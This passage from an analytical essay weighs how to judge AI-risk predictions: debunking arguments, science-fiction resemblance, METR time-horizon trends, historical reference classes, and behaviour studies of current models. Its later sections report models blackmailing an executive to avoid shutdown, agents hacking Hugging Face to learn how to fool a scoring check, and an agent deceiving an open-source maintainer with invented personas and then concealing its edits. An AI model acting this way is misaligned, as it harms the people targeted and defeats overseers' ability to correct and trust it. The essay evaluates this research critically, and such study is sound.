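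Suppose a man thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI will turn on its makers. He learns that millions of people expect it, treats this as evidence with a likelihood ratio of 3, and raises his estimate to 25%. If a debunking argument completely succeeds, he should return to 10%. He has no reason to go lower, because the argument removes only the support he got from the belief's popularity. Any safety test results he has read still count as evidence.

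The second premise is much harder to establish than the first, and Geraci's history doesn't establish it for everything in Apocalyptic AI. Moravec and Kurzweil argued from the exponential growth of computing power, which was real. If computers had stopped improving in 1975, Moravec and Kurzweil would have had trouble making a case for machines cleverer than people, however much they wanted them. The promise of immortality is more suspect, since people in every century have wanted to live forever and have found reasons for hope in whatever was available at the time.

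Cegłowski applies a similar argument to himself. He imagines visitors in funny robes who say that a UFO is coming in two years, and who make such a good case that he is completely persuaded after an hour. He recommends taking what he calls the outside view, which means ignoring their arguments and looking at the robes, the remote compound and the way they speak in unison. He knows he is easily persuaded. He used to listen to radio interviews with conspiracy theorists while driving home through the forest, and sometimes pulled over under a streetlight, convinced that a UFO was about to abduct him.

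That is a sensible reason for Cegłowski to give his own feeling of conviction little weight. Doing so should return him to what he thought before the visitors arrived, so he needs another reason to think their claim was improbable to begin with. He has plenty of such reasons for the UFO. His remaining outside arguments about AI are mostly about what the belief does to people, such as making rich men think they are Batman, and these effects don't show that the belief is false.

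Debunking arguments also apply to people who deny that AI is dangerous. Andreessen says AI safety researchers are "paid to be doomers" and that we should treat their statements accordingly. We should be equally skeptical of investors in AI who call it safe.

### Could a film be evidence against its own plot?

If studios would have made a film about a machine rebellion regardless of what real machines are like, the film has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is then evidence neither that AI is safe nor that it is dangerous.

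Films about AI rebellion would count as evidence against a real one only if studios made fewer of them in worlds where a rebellion is coming. To lower an estimate from 10% to 5%, the films would have to be about 0.47 times as common in those worlds as in safe ones. If 80% of AI films showed a rebellion in the safe worlds, only about 38% could do so in the dangerous ones. Screenwriters would have to be wrong so reliably that people could predict the future by assuming the opposite of their plots. The films might also prevent a rebellion by frightening people into taking precautions, but in that case the danger was real, and dismissing it because of the films would undo that benefit.

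People sometimes say a prediction "sounds like science fiction" when they have a better objection in mind, such as that it contains a dozen specific details, breaks a law of physics, or requires something unlike anything that has ever happened. These are good reasons to doubt a prediction, whether or not it resembles fiction.

### The class of failed apocalypses

When Andreessen calls the fear of AI an apocalypse cult, he also invites an argument from a reference class: predictions that the world is about to end have always failed, and the prediction about AI is another of them, so it will probably fail too. This reasoning isn't fallacious, and the failures are easy to find. Geraci and Robinson describe the Panacea Society, whose members bought houses in Bedford, England, to be near what they believed was the site of the Garden of Eden. The last member, Ruth Kline, died in 2012, still waiting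 for Jesus to return.

The difficulty is deciding whether the prediction about AI belongs in that class. Andreessen quotes Wikipedia's definition of millenarianism, the belief in a coming transformation of society that will change everything, and inserts AI into it in square brackets. His own essay also fits the definition. He predicts that AI will transform society and make it much better, calls developing it a moral obligation, and says in his title that it will save the world. If fitting the definition counts against people who expect AI to kill us, it counts against Andreessen as well. Geraci's main examples, Moravec and Kurzweil, were also optimists about AI.

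The definition fits so many people because it describes the shape of a prediction and leaves out the reasons for it. A page from the Social Science Research Council lists stages that religious and secular apocalypse stories share, including a threat to humanity's survival, a rescue and a utopia. It gives the example of scientists working out at the last second how to divert an asteroid. Astronomers do look for asteroids that could hit the earth. If they found one, their announcement would fit the pattern, and ignoring it for that reason would be a mistake.

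Grouping predictions by their method makes more sense. William Miller's failure discredits his arithmetic, but it is much weaker evidence against someone who predicts trouble after testing AI models. Secular forecasters who expected disaster on the basis of measurements and arguments are a closer comparison, and many of them were also wrong. Barnett and colleagues' charge that Yudkowsky and Soares reason like theologians is better than Andreessen's because it concerns how the two reached their conclusion.

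### Predictions that sounded absurd

Cegłowski's talk itself contains a good reason not to judge a prediction by how it sounds. Alchemists spent centuries trying to turn base metals into gold. Cegłowski imagines sending a modern chemistry textbook back to Isaac Newton, who would learn that we can do it, although the gold is radioactive. Newton would also read that the stars turn one element into another, and that two handfuls of a new metal can blow up a city. Cegłowski thinks it would be hard to keep this from sounding mystical.

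Space travel had a similar reception. In 1920 The New York Times ridiculed the physicist Robert Goddard for proposing to send a rocket to the moon, and compared his supposed mistake to one in Jules Verne. The paper printed a correction in July 1969, while three astronauts were on their way to the moon.

But many predictions that sounded like science fiction were wrong. In 1955 Alex Lewyt, who ran a vacuum-cleaner company, said that nuclear-powered vacuum cleaners would probably exist within ten years. They never arrived, although atomic energy did produce a weapon that would have astonished Newton. Nobody could have predicted which of the two would be built by asking which sounded more fantastic.

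The physicists who built the atomic bomb responded particularly well to a prediction that resembled scripture. Before the first test in 1945, someone asked whether the explosion might set the atmosphere on fire, which sounds at least as much like Revelation as most modern warnings about AI do. Two nitrogen nuclei can fuse into magnesium and release energy, so a self-sustaining reaction would burn up the atmosphere. The physicists worked out whether the reaction could sustain itself, decided that there was a satisfactory margin of safety, and were right.

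Cegłowski points out that the physicists who calculated whether an atomic bomb could ignite the atmosphere could trust their answer because they understood the laws of nuclear reactions fairly well. Nobody has comparable laws for predicting what a trained AI will do. In 2016 he also complained that AI risk was "completely inaccessible to experiment given our current technology". That was largely fair at the time, but researchers can now put a model in a situation where it might misbehave and see what it does.

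### Amodei's complaint

In *The Adolescence of Technology*, a January 2026 essay, Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei writes that when worry about AI peaked in 2023 and 2024, some of the least sensible people became the most prominent. He says their "off-putting language" sounded like something from religion or science fiction, and that they demanded extreme measures that the evidence didn't support. He thinks a backlash was inevitable, and that it left politicians thinking mainly about AI's opportunities just as the danger was getting closer.

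He objects to how people present these claims, whether they prophesy salvation or doom. He doesn't infer that the claims are false, and in the same essay he calls misalignment a real risk. He had explicitly made this distinction in *Machines of Loving Grace*, his 2024 essay on the benefits of AI, which criticises people who discuss uploaded minds and space exploration in an excessively "sci-fi" tone. He wrote that the tone makes people take the claims less seriously and brings in unstated assumptions about what kind of future is desirable, and that his objection wasn't about whether such technologies were possible or likely.

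His complaint about extreme actions, on the other hand, is about evidence, as is his disagreement with people who think powerful AI will inevitably seek power. He argues that they mistake a vague conceptual argument for proof, and that real models pick up a wide range of humanlike motives instead of pursuing one narrow goal. Those objections would apply even to a pessimist who wrote plainly.

Amodei uses the word "doomerism" both for the belief that doom is inevitable and for thinking about AI risks in a "quasi-religious way". A reader could easily conclude that anyone who argues for a high risk must be thinking religiously. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz objected in *On The Adolescence of Technology* that Amodei was using the word as a slur.

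Amodei himself borrows from science fiction. He opens the essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and uses HAL's line "I'm sorry, Dave" as the heading of his section on AI that turns against people. Both are illustrations, and he could delete them without weakening his argument.

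## What historical trends and comparisons can show

Amodei wants people who warn about AI to provide evidence. They usually offer measured trends and comparisons with past events, which have an advantage over films and prophecies because they are based on what happened. But any prediction about advanced AI goes beyond this evidence, and the assumptions it adds deserve as much scrutiny as those behind a prophecy or a film.

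### Sixteen hours, one year later

The best-known trend in AI is the growth of METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. In May 2026 METR set 16 hours as the limit of what its tasks could reliably measure, so suppose a model has a horizon of exactly that. If the trend continues, then

future horizon = 16 hours × 2^(days elapsed / doubling time)

In Kwa and colleagues' original trend, the time horizon doubled every 207 days. At that rate, it would reach about 54 hours after a year, or less than a week and a half of full-time work. In January, METR (2026) calculated a doubling time of just under 89 days for the period since 2024, which would give about 280 hours after a year, or seven weeks of work. After two years, the slower rate gives about 180 hours and the faster rate about 4,800.

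Both rates describe something that happened, so a forecaster can't choose between them from the measurements alone. The forecaster also has to decide which part of the past the coming year will resemble.

The estimates also depend on the choice of tasks. METR's January figures came from a set of 228 tasks, which replaced a set of 170. On the old tasks, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days, which would give about 160 hours after a year instead of 280. Switching to the new set raised GPT-5's estimated horizon by 55% and lowered that of one version of GPT-4 by 57%. METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks that take eight hours or more, and used estimates for the rest. In March, METR (2026) reported that fixing a modelling mistake had lowered recent models' horizons by up to 20%.

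The doubling time is more certain than the individual horizons. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) repeated the calculation without assuming that METR knew exactly how long each task takes people. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version. But a systematic error in the human times could shift a model's horizon by a factor of 2.3 in either direction, so a measured 16 hours might really be 7 or 37. ErnestScribbler could not test whether METR had hired more skilled people for the harder tasks, which could also change the doubling time.

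Multiplying the time horizon by the same amount isn't always equally hard for an AI, either. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) uses results from 26 AIs to work out how hard tasks of each length are for them. Difficulty hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes, so going from 3 minutes to 30 is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. METR put GPT-4o, a model from 2024, at about 6 minutes, so part of the rapid growth since then took place in this range. Later models have gone far beyond 30 minutes, so the small rise in difficulty below that can't explain all of the growth.

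### How extrapolations have turned out

Some recent forecasts based on trends were too low. In January 2026 Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the long report on AI that Luu had criticised, guessed that the longest horizon would reach 24 hours by the end of the year. By February one model was estimated at about 12 hours, although that estimate was very rough, with a 95% interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra (2026) called her forecasts for software much too conservative.

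Another forecast concerned tasks that models do without writing out their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra’s no-CoT Time Horizon* reports that researchers using data up to April 2026 had expected a time horizon of 30 minutes on these tasks by the end of the decade. They now think the horizon of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra is probably already between 15 and 40 minutes.

But extrapolations look much too high for ordinary work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Ramez Naam, who also writes science fiction, compared them with data from inside Google and OpenAI. AI agents can complete real research tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI with 80% success. Estimates based on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test problems, were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. Naam also thinks the gap is growing.

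OpenAI's *Research acceleration* gives a more mixed picture. Between March and October 2026, its agents' estimated success rose from 23% to 46% on tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. The agents did better on the longer tasks in October than they had on tasks half as long in March, so at that level of success, the length of task they could handle more than doubled in seven months. That is no slower than Kwa and colleagues' original trend. Naam's 80% standard is harder to meet because vague instructions from a researcher can ruin even a short task, though he tried to correct for this.

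Much of the disagreement is about what the trend measures. METR's tasks come with clear instructions, and software can score the results. In other fields the horizon can be far shorter. METR (2026) found the horizon 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at a computer screen, and put one Claude model's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes.

METR has since tried to measure judgement as well. In November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues added in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (2026) that these capabilities are getting harder to measure. *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026) reports that gains remain exponential on some tasks that software can check. But when models designed new tests of AI, METR's staff found none of them useful. The newest models were still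 "borderline above the bar" on such work, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

### What keeps a trend going

An exponential trend continues only if its causes do. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* notes that Gordon Moore's forecast that the number of components on a computer chip would keep doubling held up for more than 50 years. Chip companies helped make it come true by planning around it. AI companies now compete for higher time-horizon scores and spend hundreds of billions of dollars partly in the hope of keeping the curve on METR's chart rising, so the chart may be helping to cause the growth that people use it to predict.

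There are reasons to expect both faster and slower progress. *METR Time Horizons* attributes the recent speed to reinforcement learning, the stage of training that reinforces whatever led to success. Companies can increase spending on it very quickly while that spending is a small part of their budget, but once it is a large part, it can grow only about as fast as the budget. On this argument, growth should slow in 2026 or 2027.

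AI may also be speeding up its own development. Four METR researchers spent 11 weeks investigating Anthropic. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, they estimated that its models' scores on a combined index had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) and attributed most of the acceleration to help from AI. Naam reports that the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano think faster growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration.

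Outsiders can't easily settle what caused the acceleration. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so readers have to rely largely on METR's testimony. That testimony is much better than a sermon on Revelation, since METR publishes measurements that other people can reanalyse and lists the kinds of evidence it had to leave out. This is a reason to trust METR, but it doesn't prove that METR is right.

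### From ability to choice

Even a perfect forecast of the time horizon would only describe what AI systems can do. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, Zvi Mowshowitz argues from METR's findings that AI may be less than a year from building its own successors without human help. He writes that if it happens that fast, it will likely cause everyone to die. That conclusion also depends on an assumption about what such systems would choose to do, or what people would do with them.

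Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a more careful statement by Cotra, who now works at METR. She expects AIs that have been through this process to be able to "very easily overpower human civilization in a conflict". Her claim is about who would win a conflict, so someone who predicts a takeover also has to explain why a conflict would happen.

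In its summary of tests on Claude Opus 5.5, METR (2026) states that it did not try to assess the model's alignment, which roughly means whether it has the aims its developers intended. The Star's *How do you measure an AI boom?* (2026) also says that the chart of time horizons does not measure the likelihood of an AI takeover. Time horizons would rise whether the models were going to turn on people or serve them, so the rise is little evidence either way, with a likelihood ratio close to 1.

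The trend still matters because an AI can't take over without the ability to overpower people. Suppose, for illustration, that a woman thinks there is a 20% chance that AI will have this ability by 2035, and a 10% chance that an AI with the ability would use it. Her probability of a takeover is then 2%. If the trend persuades her to raise the 20% to 60%, it becomes 6%. Her neighbour makes the same revision but thinks there is only a 0.1% chance that such an AI would attack, so his probability rises from 0.02% to 0.06%. Their estimates still differ by a factor of 100, and measuring time horizons further won't bring them closer.

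Witkin goes too far in *Against the METR graph* when he writes that the benchmark gives us almost no information about whether utopian or catastrophic scenarios might occur. A system that fails at half-hour tasks can't bring about either, even though the benchmark can't show which of the two is coming.

### Which past cases?

History may help predict conduct even if a trend in ability can't. A forecaster can find a set of similar cases, called a *reference class*, and use the base rate, which is how often an outcome occurred among those cases. But every case belongs to many classes with different base rates, a difficulty philosophers call the *reference class problem*.

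A single case can belong to two groups with opposite track records. John Venn, the English logician, gave an example in *The Logic of Chance*. Suppose that living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but benefits nine out of ten people with consumption. John Smith is an Englishman with consumption, so he can't tell from either figure whether to go. He needs a record of English people with consumption who have lived in Madeira. There is no similar record for machines more capable than people.

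So people compare AI with broader classes of things, and their forecasts depend on the class they choose. If AI is like electricity, it will spread slowly. Thomas Edison opened a power station in New York in 1882, but American factories saw large gains in productivity only in the 1920s, after their owners had rebuilt them around electric motors. Electricity has also killed many people by accident, and engineers responded with fuses, insulation and wiring codes. If AI follows this pattern, we should expect decades of adjustment and regular accidents, but we shouldn't expect AI to rise up against people.

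If AI is like nuclear weapons, a few governments will control it, and the danger will depend on their decisions. Two nuclear bombs destroyed cities in 1945, and nobody has used one in war since, despite some near misses. But a bomb has no aims, so the history of nuclear weapons can't include a case in which a weapon turned on its owners.

Past arrivals of a stronger people suggest a worse outcome. Hernán Cortés and his local allies overthrew the Aztec Empire about two years after he landed in Mexico, and the population of the Americas may have fallen by 90% in the century or so after 1492. Disease caused much of that decline, and it has no obvious counterpart in AI. Outcomes also varied. Ethiopia, for example, defeated an Italian invasion in 1896 and kept its independence for another 40 years.

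Finally, AI might be like a new species. The moa, a group of giant flightless birds, died out within about two centuries of people reaching New Zealand. People weren't hostile to the moa, but they ate them and burned their forests. Most new arrivals do less damage, though. By a rule of thumb in biology, about a tenth of the species that establish themselves in a new place become pests.

Suppose a forecaster assigns a probability of human extinction of 0% if AI is like electricity, 1% if it is like nuclear weapons, 10% if it is like a stronger people and 30% if it is like a new species. If he gives these comparisons weights of 60%, 20%, 15% and 5%, his overall estimate is

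0 + 0.2% + 1.5% + 1.5% = 3.2%

With weights of 20%, 20%, 30% and 30%, the estimate nearly quadruples to 12.2%, although he has learned nothing new about AI or history. All these numbers are invented.

A better approach is to ask what caused the outcome in each class and whether AI shares that cause. The moa died out because settlers wanted food and land and the birds couldn't stop them. To know whether AI resembles those settlers, we would already have to know whether it will have aims of its own and be able to pursue them against resistance, which is what we hoped to learn from the comparison.

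### AI as normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor make the most developed case for comparing AI with electricity. They object that utopian and dystopian visions both treat AI like a separate species. They offer "normal technology" as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation about how to treat it. They count electricity and the internet as normal too, so the term doesn't imply that AI is unimportant.

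In "AI as Normal Technology", Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor distinguish between inventing a method, building useful products with it and getting people to adopt them. Fast progress in a laboratory need not mean fast change elsewhere, because organisations take years to rearrange their work and regulators are slow to trust software where mistakes can kill. Narayanan and Kapoor also think people can keep control of advanced AI with familiar measures such as monitoring, fail-safes and limits on what a system can access.

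In the Substack essay *AI is Not Normal Technology*, oliviahelens grants that Narayanan and Kapoor are probably closer to right than wrong on whether the labour market will be unrecognisable in 2035. But the essay calls it a non sequitur to infer from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies and therefore normal. The effects may be gradual only at first.

This objection is valid but limited. Electricity is a good reference class for how quickly businesses adopt a technology, because they had to adopt electricity too, but a poor one for whether a system will resist control, because electric motors can't. Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about control therefore has to rest on their claims about fail-safes and monitoring, which people can test on AI directly.

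The two camps also tend to look at different evidence. In *The Frontier Is Much More Jagged Than You Think*, Hanania writes that people who consider AI normal prefer market indicators, while those who expect it to save or destroy the world listen to people in the industry. His critics extrapolate from measurements such as METR's. Market prices may be good evidence about profits in the next few years but not about human extinction, because nobody could collect on a bet that it will happen.

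### No base rate for extinction

In a 2024 essay, *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that estimates of extinction from AI lack a usable reference class. An insurer can estimate the chance of a car accident from millions of similar journeys. Scientists can use well-tested physics to help estimate the chance of an asteroid strike. Narayanan and Kapoor think extinction by AI has neither a record of similar cases nor an adequate theory, so forecasters can rely only on personal judgement. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 3%, while the median superforecaster (someone with an excellent record on other questions) put it at 0.38%.

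One reply is that people can make useful forecasts without a base rate. Scott Alexander defended this view in 2024, pointing out that events good forecasters give a 20% chance happen about 20% of the time, even when each event can happen only once. Narayanan and Kapoor answer that success on ordinary questions doesn't show skill with very rare events. If a forecaster says 1% whenever the true chance of a disaster is one in 10,000, it would take about 300 such forecasts without a disaster to show that she was overestimating the risk.

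Narayanan and Kapoor are right that these estimates are too shaky to justify a drastic law on their own. But the same problem applies to the claim that the risk is negligible. If no past case is similar enough to AI to support an estimate of 10%, none supports 0.001% either, and the success of earlier technologies becomes much less reassuring. A government also can't wait for a well-founded number, because leaving AI alone is a decision too. It can still prefer measures worth having at either probability, such as better computer security, which Narayanan and Kapoor also favour.

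### Predicting believers

History works better when the prediction is about people. In Patheos' *The Bible and the Bots*, the New Testament scholar James McGrath asks how religions would respond to fully intelligent machines. He thinks we have "less need to rely on fictional scenarios" because we can look at how believers responded to Copernicus, Galileo and Newton. From that history, he expects responses to vary, and to differ more between fundamentalists and mainstream believers than between religions.

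He also shows how an interpretation might change. In Genesis, God makes human beings in his image, which seems to leave machines out. But a few chapters later Adam has a son in his own image, so a Christian could argue that people pass the image on to what they make.

McGrath's reference class suits his question because the old cases and the new one all involve believers responding to something their scriptures didn't obviously mention, and his prediction doesn't depend on what AIs will want. Got Questions' claim that scripture refutes conscious AI fits the pattern he describes. The comparison may fail where the new case differs most, because a machine, unlike the planets Galileo studied, might say whether it believes in God. McGrath accepts that real machines could overturn his conclusions, and he thinks storytellers such as Asimov can help people consider the questions in the meantime.

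### Have predictions of doom always failed?

Secular predictions of disaster have failed too, including some based on measurements. In *The Population Bomb* (1968), the biologist Paul Ehrlich predicted that hundreds of millions of people would starve to death in the 1970s. Population grew about as fast as he expected, but new varieties of wheat and rice let farmers grow far more food. In 1960 C.P. Snow, a novelist who had trained as a physicist, said it was certain that some nuclear bombs would go off within ten years as countries built more of them. None did except in tests, which he presumably didn't mean.

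Ehrlich extended one curve and underestimated how people would respond to it. Someone who extends METR's AI curve could make the same mistake.

But such warnings are sometimes right. In 2002 The Times-Picayune described how a hurricane could flood New Orleans, and Katrina did so three years later. In 2007 four microbiologists in Hong Kong warned that coronaviruses in horseshoe bats, combined with the eating of exotic mammals, were a time bomb. A related virus caused a pandemic 12 years later, though scientists still dispute how it reached people. Listing only Ehrlich's and Snow's failed warnings repeats the mistake of science fiction's admirers, who list only its correct predictions.

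Some warnings prevent the disasters they predict. Programmers spent years correcting software that would have misread the year 2000, and little went wrong. To find out whether the danger was real, we have to look at places that did less to prepare. Italy, for example, started late and had few serious problems, which suggests that at least some of the alarm was excessive.

Recent warnings about AI are more urgent. Mother Jones quotes *AI 2027*'s lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, as saying in November 2026 that an intelligence explosion seems to be coming in 2027 "after all". Paul Christiano, an OpenAI board member speaking for himself, saw a "reasonable chance" that within six months a disaster would kill very large numbers of people or someone would overthrow the government. Mother Jones notes that these warnings come from a small community and that Christiano and Cotra are married, so the warnings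 are not independent. It also describes the prediction of a takeover by May as an outlier even within that community.

These warnings have dates, but "reasonable chance" is hard to score. Suppose it means 20%, while a sceptic says 1%. If the six months pass quietly, the likelihood ratio is 80/99, or about 0.81, so one failed warning should barely reduce confidence in the person who gave it. After ten independent warnings with no disaster, the ratio is about 0.12, which is a good reason to stop trusting such warnings.

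### What survivors can record

This kind of scoring does not work for warnings of extinction or prophecies of the end of the world, because nobody survives to record a correct one. Even if such warnings came true on 500 planets out of 1,000, historians on the other 500 would know only of warnings that had proved false.

Our survival may still be evidence about past dangers. The philosopher John Leslie imagined a man who survives a firing squad because all 50 marksmen miss. The man would be foolish to dismiss this on the grounds that he otherwise wouldn't be there to wonder about it, because his survival suggests that they meant to miss. By the same reasoning, our survival suggests that the dangers so far were not enormous. Milan Ćirković, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom argued in 2010 that survivors are nevertheless likely to underestimate such dangers, and philosophers still disagree about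 how to correct for this.

Humans have survived natural dangers for at least 200,000 years, which is long enough to be reassuring. If natural causes had a one in 14,000 chance of wiping us out each year, we would have had less than a one in a million chance of lasting that long. Andrew Snyder-Beattie, Toby Ord and Michael Bonsall used this calculation in 2019 to argue that the annual risk is almost certainly lower. They also checked it against how long other mammals and early human species lasted. This check helps because we would be here to count those species whether or not they had died out.

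None of those years included a machine more capable than people, so the calculation doesn't apply to AI. Even the record for nuclear weapons is short. If they had a 1% chance of ending humanity every year, we would have had about a 45% chance of surviving the last 80 years.

Disasters that don't kill everyone leave survivors who can record them. The Black Death killed at least a third of Europe's population, and the influenza of 1918 killed tens of millions of people worldwide. Historical records are therefore evidence that catastrophes can be very large, and we can also use them to check how often warnings about catastrophes were right.

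The historical record could help test predictions about AI. Someone who expects people to lose control of AI gradually should expect smaller disasters first, which people would survive and could count. If AI systems became much more capable over many years without causing any, that would be good evidence against a gradual loss of control. It would be much weaker evidence against the view that an AI would behave well until it was sure of winning, because on that view there would be no earlier disasters either.

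## What the behaviour of existing AI systems shows

There is no historical record of machines more capable than people, so the most direct evidence about how AI behaves comes from observing today's less capable systems. Some of that evidence comes from tests built around an invented plot, which makes it hard to tell whether a model is showing how it would behave in a real situation or just continuing a story.

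### Blackmail at Summit Bridge

In June 2025 Anthropic published a study, *Agentic Misalignment*. In its best-known experiment, researchers put a language model in charge of email at an invented company, Summit Bridge, and told it to promote American industrial competitiveness. The emails it read showed that an executive named Kyle Johnson planned to shut it down at five o'clock that afternoon and replace it, and that he was having an affair. Nobody told the model to use this information, but it could threaten to reveal the affair unless Johnson cancelled the shutdown.

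The researchers tested 16 models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, xAI, DeepSeek and others. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash resorted to blackmail in 96% of runs, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. Some other models resorted to it far less often. Anthropic said it had seen no evidence of this kind of behaviour in real use.

The plot is close to HAL's story in *2001*, but the researchers wrote the threat, the secret and the deadline themselves, so the only finding is how the model responded.

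Even the response is hard to interpret. A model that has read thousands of thrillers may treat the emails as the start of another one, in which a secret affair and a deadline must matter to the plot. That would make the blackmail rate too high as a guide to real offices. Anthropic's own researchers now favour an explanation of this kind in *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). Alternatively, the model may recognise a test and behave better than it otherwise would, in which case the rate would be too low.

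Anthropic looked for signs of this by asking Claude Opus 4 to consider, before acting, whether it was being tested. It blackmailed Johnson in 55.1% of the runs where it wrote that the situation was real, but in only 6.5% of those where it wrote that it was in a test. This counts against the view that the model blackmails people only when it has identified them as imaginary. The result isn't conclusive, because the researchers didn't control which conclusion the model reached, and what a model writes about its situation may not determine its behaviour.

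### The chimpanzee and the actor

The most thorough criticism of such studies came from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) examines research on "scheming", which means secretly pursuing goals that people would not approve of. It compares this research to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach language to apes.

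Allen and Beatrix Gardner taught a chimpanzee called Washoe 132 signs. When she first saw a swan, she signed "water bird", and many people thought apes would soon talk to us. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every exchange between his own chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, and its trainers. He found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim once produced a "sentence" of 16 signs, but it consisted of repeated requests for an orange.

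Summerfield and colleagues allow that AI could scheme, now or later, but they think researchers have relied too much on striking anecdotes, as the Gardners did when they studied language in chimpanzees. In one famous story, GPT-4 hires a worker through the website TaskRabbit and deceives him by claiming to be blind. People who repeat the story seldom mention that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and operated the website for the model.

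Critics also complain that some studies lack a comparison condition. In one study, models gave wrong answers to dangerous questions after researchers told them to, which may show only that models follow instructions. In other studies, the cover story makes an ordinary result sound sinister. Nobody would be alarmed if a model wavered between recommending two desserts after receiving conflicting instructions. But if it wavers between finishing its task and shutting itself down, the result can be reported as AI resisting being switched off.

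The blackmail study has a related weakness. Summerfield and colleagues point out that the scenario, as described in the study itself, ruled out other ways of reaching the goal and put strong pressure on the model. The 96% is therefore not an estimate of how often an AI in an office would blackmail someone. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster tells us little about how he will behave outside the theatre.

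The paper also replies to eight anticipated objections, one of which is that a single bad case is enough to reveal a danger. It accepts that anecdotes can draw attention to a risk, but asks for evidence that the behaviour recurs. That is a fair demand, and the blackmail study partly meets it, since Anthropic ran the scenario many times and counted the results. However, every run used much the same contrived situation.

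Another objection is that a model able to scheme is dangerous whether or not it is inclined to. Summerfield and colleagues answer that a fully compliant model is less dangerous because people can tell it what to do. Anthropic had tried something similar by adding instructions not to exploit anyone's personal affairs, and blackmail became less common but did not stop.

The comparison with the actor also has a weakness. An actor can play a part safely because he knows when he is on stage. A model could do real damage while playing a part if it can't tell an invented scenario from a real one, or if a test is connected to the real world in a way nobody noticed.

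### What happened at Hugging Face

In July 2026 OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on a test of hacking skill. Each agent had to break into a piece of practice software and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof. OpenAI meant the agents to work alone, and some of the tasks were impossible because of mistakes in the test.

OpenAI later invited two researchers from METR and one from Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, to study what the agents did. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and about 700 of them went on to attack Hugging Face.

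The agents had worked out within hours how to produce the correct string for any task. But they had also read the paper describing the test, and they expected an automatic marker to check how they had obtained the string. Most of them joined the attack to find out how the marker worked so that they could fool it. In a sample of 100 agents that joined at the busiest time, 97 expressed an interest in the scoring system. As far as the investigators know, OpenAI had never set up this check, so the agents could have passed just by handing in the string.

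The agents knew that the attack went beyond their task. One acknowledged this and carried on, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Some had scruples. One agent suggested to the others that it email a researcher to ask for access to his data. Another vetoed this as an attempt to manipulate a real person, and the first agent dropped the idea, although it had been using a computer that the group had hacked. Hardly any of the agents considered alerting a human, and none alerted one.

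All this rests on the reasoning that the agents wrote out as they worked, which Summerfield and colleagues warn against reading as a literal record of thought. There was also far too much of it for the three investigators to read, so they had other AI systems do most of the classifying, and they did not have time to check the figures on motive closely. But the messages and the break-in do not depend on interpretation. Hugging Face's servers were real, and Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI did not know about the attack while it was happening.

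It is less clear how typical the agents were. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* describes the main model involved as an internal prototype that the company did not intend to release. In a short summary of the investigation, Greenblatt (2026) attributes only about 5% of the activity to GPT-5.6 Sol, the other model he names. The investigators also studied only agents that had found the message board. Over 90% of those already using it when the attack began joined in, but many thousands of other agents never found it.

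### Ten runs out of 122

Two weeks later AISI had an incident of its own. It ran a hacking test 122 times with seven models, and in 10 of those runs agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* attributes 17 of the actions to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two to GPT-5.6 Sol.

In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project. It invented several people to pressure the volunteer who had to approve the change. When someone challenged it in public, it edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless. The volunteer rejected the code, and AISI has found no resulting harm.

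Nobody had told the agent to deceive anyone, and AISI's staff had not written a scenario in which lying was the obvious next move. This answers part of the complaint about contrived scenarios. But the staff had given the agents open access to the internet and switched off the developers' safety filters. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions also led the agent to believe that it could not succeed within the rules. AISI can't yet say to what extent the agent believed the test was fictional. If it did believe this, it was mistaken, and the belief did not make the volunteer any safer.

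Most of the 19 actions belonged to a single line of activity by one agent, so they are not 19 independent pieces of evidence. That agent also left public messages offering to collaborate, and later agents found its accounts and used them. Like films that copy one original, the later cases add less evidence than the same number of independent cases would.

### How often?

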